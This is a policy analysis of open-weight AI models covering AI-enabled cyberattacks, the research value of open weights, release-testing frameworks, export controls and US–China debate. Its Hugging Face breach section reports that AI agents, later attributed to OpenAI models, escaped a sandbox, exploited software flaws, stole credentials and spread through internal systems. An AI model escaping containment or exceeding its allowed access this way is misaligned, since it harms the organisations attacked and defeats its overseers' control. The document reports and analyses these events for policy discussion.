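Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to the frameworks together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to hosted models. The most prominent framework, Artex, was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-backed groups were using it.

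The NCSC did not estimate how many attackers used open models and how many used resellers, so its report cannot show how much harm the open models added. Without open models, some attackers would have bought access to Claude or ChatGPT instead, though a host might have closed their accounts.

Some evidence suggests that criminals preferred hosted models until recently. In July an expert told Axios that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT because open models required more skill and computing power (*AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*, 2026). Ready-made frameworks reduce the skill an attacker needs, and hosting companies reduce the need to own hardware. The July and November accounts could therefore both be accurate.

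The NCSC also found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The frameworks produced so much conspicuous network traffic that defenders could easily detect them, though later versions may be harder to detect. For now, the main change is that attacks are cheaper and faster, and attackers can keep trying for longer. If an organisation has left an old password or an unprotected server online for years without trouble, an attacker is now much more likely to find it.

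### What researchers and users gain

Independent researchers need weights for some kinds of work. To study what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, they have to record and change its internal values, which an ordinary API does not allow. Qi, Wei and colleagues needed to retrain models to show that supposedly durable safeguards could fail. AISI uses open weights for some of its safety research. Outsiders can also check a developer's claims about a model more easily when they can run the same file and repeat the tests.

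Access to a model's weights does not guarantee that anyone will find a particular fault, and attackers can study the weights too. They may find weaknesses that also work against similar closed models. If they had probed a closed model directly, its host would have had a better chance of noticing.

Running a model on one's own computers has benefits besides privacy. A business can keep using the exact version it has tested, and a school with a poor internet connection can use the model offline.

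Open weights also help people the largest developers may neglect. A group that could never afford to train a frontier model can adapt one to a minority language, or to a specialised job such as drafting legal documents or taking medical notes. Tse and colleagues add that this spreads the ability to develop and judge AI beyond a few companies and rich countries.

Lower prices show up even in AISI's hacking tests. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far as the others. A company that wants to check its own network every night might still prefer it, but criminals can take advantage of the same prices.

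### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, Hugging Face used an open-weight model to help investigate an attack on its systems. An AI agent, a system that plans and acts without step-by-step instructions, had uploaded a malicious dataset. The dataset exploited two flaws in the software that processes such files, which let the agent run code on one of Hugging Face's machines. Over a weekend, the agent collected passwords and other credentials and moved into several groups of internal computers.

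The agent left a log of more than 17,000 events, which Hugging Face first tried to analyze with leading hosted AI models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the investigators had to submit real attack commands and malicious code, and that the hosts blocked these requests because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) gives the same account.

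The investigators then ran GLM-5.2 on their own computers, so the analysis didn't send the credentials in the log outside the company. The model helped them reconstruct the attack, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys in hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face advised other organisations to have a capable model ready to run locally before an attack, but added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

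Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but the practical problem it describes is plausible. AISI had found GLM-5.2 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking. An investigator needs a model that can analyze malicious code, and one that does this well can probably also help write it.

Hosts could solve part of the problem by giving approved security teams a version with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. But approval takes time, and a company under attack may not have it yet. Even with approval, the company would have to send stolen passwords and other sensitive material to the host.

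A developer that keeps its weights private can still lose control of what a model does. When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, it did not know which model had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. They had escaped from a sandbox, a test environment meant to be cut off from the internet, by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face had therefore used a downloadable model to investigate damage done by models that OpenAI was supposed to contain.

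### Where the experts disagree

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* neither endorses open release in general nor calls for an end to it. It suggests that the benefits may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will accept. For stronger models, it advises developers to test the models before releasing the weights, including versions altered to cause harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also calls for tests under malicious fine-tuning, and says that some models might enable serious misuse if released openly, even with safeguards.

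*Beyond the Binary* (2026) acknowledges that open-weight models have not yet led to widespread catastrophic misuse, but warns against treating this as evidence of safety. That warning is too strong for older models, since years of public use without a catastrophe are some evidence that they were not catastrophically dangerous. It is fair for newer models, because no model available in 2025 could do what K3 did in AISI's simulated network.

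People also disagree about whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more. Supporters of openness argue that more people can look for flaws and build protective tools. Zhang replies that a defender has to guard every way in, while an attacker needs only one, and cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards attackers benefiting more in the short term. David Chismon of the NCSC has made a similar prediction, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough to run unattended. The NCSC had earlier forecast that capable open models would probably make it easier to build tools for both attack and defence. Which side benefits more may therefore depend less on the models than on how quickly ordinary organisations repair their systems.

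Researchers also disagree about which dangers to count. Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it, because they see no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes this more likely. The Hugging Face breach gives their view some support, since the models that escaped were closed. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that anyone who builds on an open model inherits its flaws, which could include an ability to evade monitoring.

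Governments and companies also disagree. In 2024 a US Commerce Department agency, the NTIA, found that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions on open weights. Toh and Jain list Anthropic and OpenAI as supporters of closed frontier models, and Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face as supporters of open ones. Those positions mostly match what each company sells, though OpenAI has released the open-weight gpt-oss models and Meta has moved towards closed models.

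For Tse and colleagues, how much danger is acceptable depends partly on how well a society can withstand an attack. By that standard, the same model could be safe enough to release in a country with good computer security and too dangerous in one without it. But a developer that posts the model's weights for anyone to download releases it in both countries.

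## What controls are left to developers and governments?

A developer that regrets releasing one model can still keep the next one closed. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, then its most advanced model family, with open weights. That July, *Beyond the Binary* still counted Meta as a consistent supporter of open release. In 2026 Meta kept its strongest new models, called Muse, closed but continued to release smaller open ones.

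IBM had tried something similar with the PS/2, but rivals kept building machines with IBM's older bus. Meta's own older models soon fall behind, so it has more to fear from other developers' new ones. In late July 2026, Chinese open-weight models held nine of the top ten places on OpenRouter's leaderboard, according to Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* (2026). Closing Muse lets Meta decide who uses it, but Meta has little influence over what else people can download.

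That would change if most developers closed their best models. Foundation Capital, a venture capital firm, explains that American developers have more reason to do so because they earn most of their money from their models, and any host can sell the same service once the weights are public. Chinese developers give up less by releasing weights, because hosted models earn far less in China and many Western companies won't buy from them directly. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) adds that Chinese companies are short of chips, which makes it hard to serve many customers while training the next model. Releasing the weights lets other companies do the hosting. If Webster is right, American limits on chip sales may be one reason Chinese developers release so many models.

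### Testing the model an attacker could make

A developer cannot add safeguards to weights it has already released, so Tse and colleagues put most of the work before release. In their framework, published in November 2026, they ask developers to test a deliberately altered version of the model, roughly as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, makes some of the strongest open-weight models, so it helped write rules that cover its own business.

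Asking a finished model dangerous questions reveals only the minimum it can do. Tse and colleagues want testers to also retrain the model on harmful material, edit its weights, merge it with other models and compress it, because outsiders can do the same. Auditors would need the weights to run these tests. The framework also cites research that found removing safeguards makes a bigger difference in larger models, so a developer should estimate this difference before deciding how large a model to train.

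Suppose a developer tests its models for hacking ability on a scale from 0 to 100. It will host a model that scores up to 70, but will release a model's weights only if it scores 55 or less. Its new model scores 50 at first, then 62 after staff remove the safeguards and train it on hacking. The developer can host this model but should not release its weights, which it would have considered safe to release if it had tested only the unaltered version.

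The framework then sorts models into three zones.

| Zone | Judgement | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is acceptable, even from versions without safeguards | Releases the weights with documentation and watches for problems |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with extra precautions | Releases in stages, admits only vetted researchers, or hosts the model while it decides about the weights |
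| Red | The model crosses a line for a particular danger, such as biological weapons | Suspends or postpones the release |

If a developer finds out after release that a model belonged in the red zone, the developer has to rely on hosts, download sites and defenders to limit the damage.

The proposal's weak point is that it leaves so much to the developer's judgement. Tse and colleagues say the limit should be lower for open models but give no figure. They want developers to make one overall judgement of the model's abilities, its likely users, the places they might use it and society's defences. Two careful developers could disagree about the same model, and a developer racing a competitor has a reason to judge the risk acceptable.

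Tse and colleagues also base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that surpasses them gets the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well behind them gets a simpler check. This saves effort, but a model well behind the frontier in 2028 could still be more dangerous than anything available today. They partly allow for this by asking developers to review their limits as models' abilities grow.

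In Europe, testing is partly a legal matter. The European Union's AI Act has a code of practice under which developers of the riskiest general-purpose models, including open ones, test them against attack and report serious incidents. Signing the code is voluntary, but it is a recognised way to comply with the Act. A company that substantially alters a model can also take on a developer's duties for the new version.

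### Releasing in stages or tiers

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Because the model's abilities could help attackers as well as defenders, Z.AI first let vetted security partners examine it in controlled settings. It then offered broader access and an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety tests. Z.AI issued its release statement on 14 August 2026, and EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported on 22 October that the model was available to download. The partners therefore probably had some weeks to look for weaknesses that the model could exploit.

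*Beyond the Binary*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes tiers of access that could be permanent. Most models would stay open to everyone. If a model exceeded a safety limit but was valuable for science, only researchers whose credentials had been checked could download it, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank restrict access to approved users. Other people could use the model in a sandbox without getting the weights. The think tank accepts that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these tiers.

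Meta used a version of the middle tier for LLaMA in 2023, and the weights leaked within weeks. A sandbox avoids this risk, but its operator has to provide the chips and decide which experiments to allow. Researchers who want to try removing a model's safeguards would need a sandbox that allows retraining.

Tiers also work poorly if only some developers use them. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. *Beyond the Binary* notes that the May 2025 update of DeepSeek's open-weight R1 beat Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks didn't measure knowledge of weapons, so R1 was not necessarily as dangerous. But DeepSeek didn't have to apply Anthropic's standard, which is why the think tank wants government safety institutes to develop shared limits.

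### Chips and rented computers

Governments have controls that developers lack, such as limits on chip sales. In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic said that limiting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China was the most efficient way to keep it from building stronger models than the United States does. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that China makes too few chips to overtake American developers without American chips.

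Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that export controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but points out that DeepSeek still produced competitive models by making its methods more efficient. So the controls can slow a company down without stopping it from getting close to the frontier.

Chip limits are unlikely to prevent a determined company from ever training a model the size of Kimi K3. By the rough estimate given earlier, K3's main training run needed 8.7 million hours of work from H100 chips, which a company with 10,000 of them could finish in about 36 days and one with 2,000 in about six months. Chip limits are more likely to reduce the number of experiments a company can run beforehand, delay a much larger successor and restrict how many customers it can serve. They have no effect on weights that are already public.

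A Chinese company can also rent chips abroad. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a briefing from the policy institute IAPS, estimates that rented chips could increase China's computing supply by at least 60 percent in 2026. For years the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, held that it had no authority over cloud services.

In November 2026, BIS (2026) issued a rule to close this gap. The rule controls what data centres may do with their chips, which avoids the question of whether renting is an export. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres now need a licence to use advanced American chips to provide "significant" computing to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China. The rule also requires licences to send such chips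 to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned businesses there.

This could stop Moonshot from training its next model in a rented Malaysian data centre, but it doesn't stop an American cloud company from running K3 for American customers. American policy has also been inconsistent. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes how the government had reopened a route for Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, which helps Chinese developers make up for the shortage that the controls are meant to cause.

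A government could go further and order hosting companies to refuse certain models or to check who their customers are. Most of K3's users depend on a host, so the order would reach many of them, but not people who own enough hardware, rent from a host in another country or use a smaller model. Someone could also upload an altered copy under a new name. Researchers have methods for tracing a copy to its original model, but Tse and colleagues acknowledge that a determined person can defeat these methods.

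### Download sites and government contracts

Most people get weights from a few websites, such as Hugging Face, GitHub and the Chinese site ModelScope. A government could require a site to remove a model, or to give it only to people who have proved their identity. This would deter casual users and make honest mistakes less common, though a site in another country could ignore the requirement. Someone who had already downloaded the weights could also post them elsewhere, as happened with LLaMA, so the requirement would work best if it applied before the first upload.

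Government purchasing is easier to control, because the government is the customer. It can refuse to buy products built on Chinese models and write that condition into its contracts. A large supplier might then drop those models from all its products to avoid maintaining two versions, though it would first have to find out which models it was using.

Such rules address the House chairmen's November warning about American dependence on Chinese models, but they do little about misuse. They wouldn't affect criminal groups, which don't bid for government contracts, and a private company could keep using Qwen unless its government customers objected.

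### American export rules

Export rules can restrict a model before release, while its developer still has the only copies. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes how, in January 2025, the Biden administration placed export controls on the weights of certain closed models, which their developers were already keeping private, but excluded weights that anyone could download. The exclusion makes practical sense because requiring a licence is no use once people abroad have the file.

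The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 was the first US export control applied to an AI model in use, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. The next day, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 under an MIT licence and advertised it as available across borders. Z.AI must have begun preparing the release before the order, but the timing helped its business because foreign customers had just seen an American model shut down and could keep GLM-5.2.

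Just Security published an argument against a government licence requirement for new American open-weight models. Developers would have to know who their users were, which is impossible if anyone can download the model, so the requirement would amount to a ban on open release. It would also do little about misuse inside the United States. The objection is strong for ordinary models. For a model that had failed a serious safety test, preventing open release would be the purpose of the rule, though domestic misuse would still need a different law.

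### China's talks and draft controls

Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, so Beijing probably has more power over future releases than Washington does. In early July 2026, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS. In a speech at a Shanghai conference on 17 July, Chinese leader Xi Jinping urged attendees to encourage open source and called for laws and monitoring to keep AI secure. Moonshot released K3's weights ten days later.

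Webster thinks the speech suggests that the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. He points out that it could have stopped K3 but chose not to. He doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a ban, because the authorities already watch the Chinese internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware. He thinks a serious cyber threat to Chinese interests could change officials' minds.

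On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published draft export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026) and *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) describe what the draft covers, and EconoTimes adds details about hacking tools.

| Treatment | Examples |
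|---|---|
| Export prohibited | Core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data; AI agents for national defence or core government work; technology for generating malicious code |
| Export restricted | Technology for finding software vulnerabilities |
| Outside the controls | Use through an API, website or app; technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers |

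The draft treats hosted models the opposite way from the American order of June. Foreigners could keep using a Chinese model through an API, but a company might need permission to install a model containing restricted technology on servers abroad. Beijing would get the advantages of hosting, since Chinese companies would keep their foreign customers and still be able to cut off their access.

The draft would not affect K3 and GLM-5.3, because they are already public. Its effect on new releases is less clear. The ministry promised simpler licensing for exports of open-source technology, which suggests that some future open models would need a licence, but it also said that most AI technology would remain free to export. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports the ministry's assurance that the revision was routine and not aimed at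 any country. Consultation on the draft ran until 15 November, but exporters had to register certain transfers from the day it appeared.

Officials who license models one by one need a reliable way to tell which are dangerous. CNAS warns that without one, they will sometimes judge wrongly, and a model they approve by mistake will spread worldwide. Chinese controls also don't bind developers elsewhere. If China's companies stopped releasing their best models, Nvidia, Mistral and others could still publish theirs, though the public might have only weaker models for a time.

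### The American debate over Chinese models

K3's launch in July and reports that US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models prompted an open letter. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) gives the text, dated 24 July, and reports more than 270 signatories by 3 August. They include IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Lenovo, which bought IBM's PC business. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend.

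The signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that altered versions are hard to trace. They argue against prohibition because defenders need models as capable as the attackers', outsiders can find faults in open models, and a few closed providers would be single points of failure. They ask the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions". Most of these companies sell chips, cloud services or applications, and all three businesses benefit from cheap models.

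Some arguments for restriction concern intellectual property, and others are economic. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, referring to the distillation allegations, warned that "open source is not open season on American IP". According to ICLE's *Open Models, Closed Minds*, which rejects the economic argument, Dean Ball of OpenAI thinks free models discourage companies from investing in the frontier, and that the state would eventually have to provide AI as a public service. The version of the essay published by Truth on the Market replies that customers will pay for frontier models if they remain far better, and that if customers switch, the extra quality was not worth the price.

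This reply is too quick. A company that expects a free rival within months may still invest, but less than it otherwise would, even if customers would have valued the result. Nobody in the exchange measures this effect, but the very high valuations of American developers suggest that it has not been crippling so far.

Anthropic was the only major frontier developer that did not sign. In its separate statement, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models, and called those without dangerous abilities "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition without making anyone safer, because people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked for chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently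 capable models, open or closed.

Amodei agreed with much of the letter but not with its assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that the reverse is true in biology, where defences take years to put in place.

Foundation Capital says these requests "amount to something close" to a ban. Whether they do depends on what a model must do to pass. If it only had to refuse dangerous requests, most open models could pass. If a dangerously capable model had to stay safe after an attacker altered it, probably none could pass today, because nobody has yet made safeguards that reliably survive such changes. Amodei's proposal would exempt less capable models, so the effect would be close to a ban at the frontier and slight elsewhere. Anthropic sells only hosted models, so it would lose less from such a rule than its open competitors. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's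 proposals for regulating open AI models* also suggests this, while accepting that Anthropic's security concerns are credible.

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* takes a position between the letter's and a ban. It calls a ban "a terrible idea" but argues that a developer who publishes a model's weights should still have a duty to reduce foreseeable risks. The letter's signatories accept testing and protections tied to demonstrated harms, so the two sides are closer on this than the debate over bans suggests.

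Compulsory American tests would still not cover a model released from China. Amodei acknowledges that testing has to be global to work and hopes that Beijing will cooperate at least on biological weapons. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments took a small step toward cooperation by setting up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other.

### A safe harbour in exchange for open releases

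Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes to compete with Chinese models by rewarding American developers for releasing weights. The leading companies have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law, so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation without being accused of collusion. Under the proposal, Congress would grant it, but any company that used the protection would have to release capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

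The schedule matters because businesses want to know that a better version is coming before they build on a model. American open releases are now occasional and voluntary, which the think tank considers a main reason developers choose Qwen or DeepSeek. Regular American releases would make developers less dependent on China without taking away any models they use now.

The companies might decline the offer. They keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation, which releasing the weights would make easier. Congress would also have to decide how capable the released models must be. Companies could meet a low standard with models that few people wanted, while a high standard would require the independent evaluators to judge, before each deadline, whether a model was safe to give to everyone permanently.
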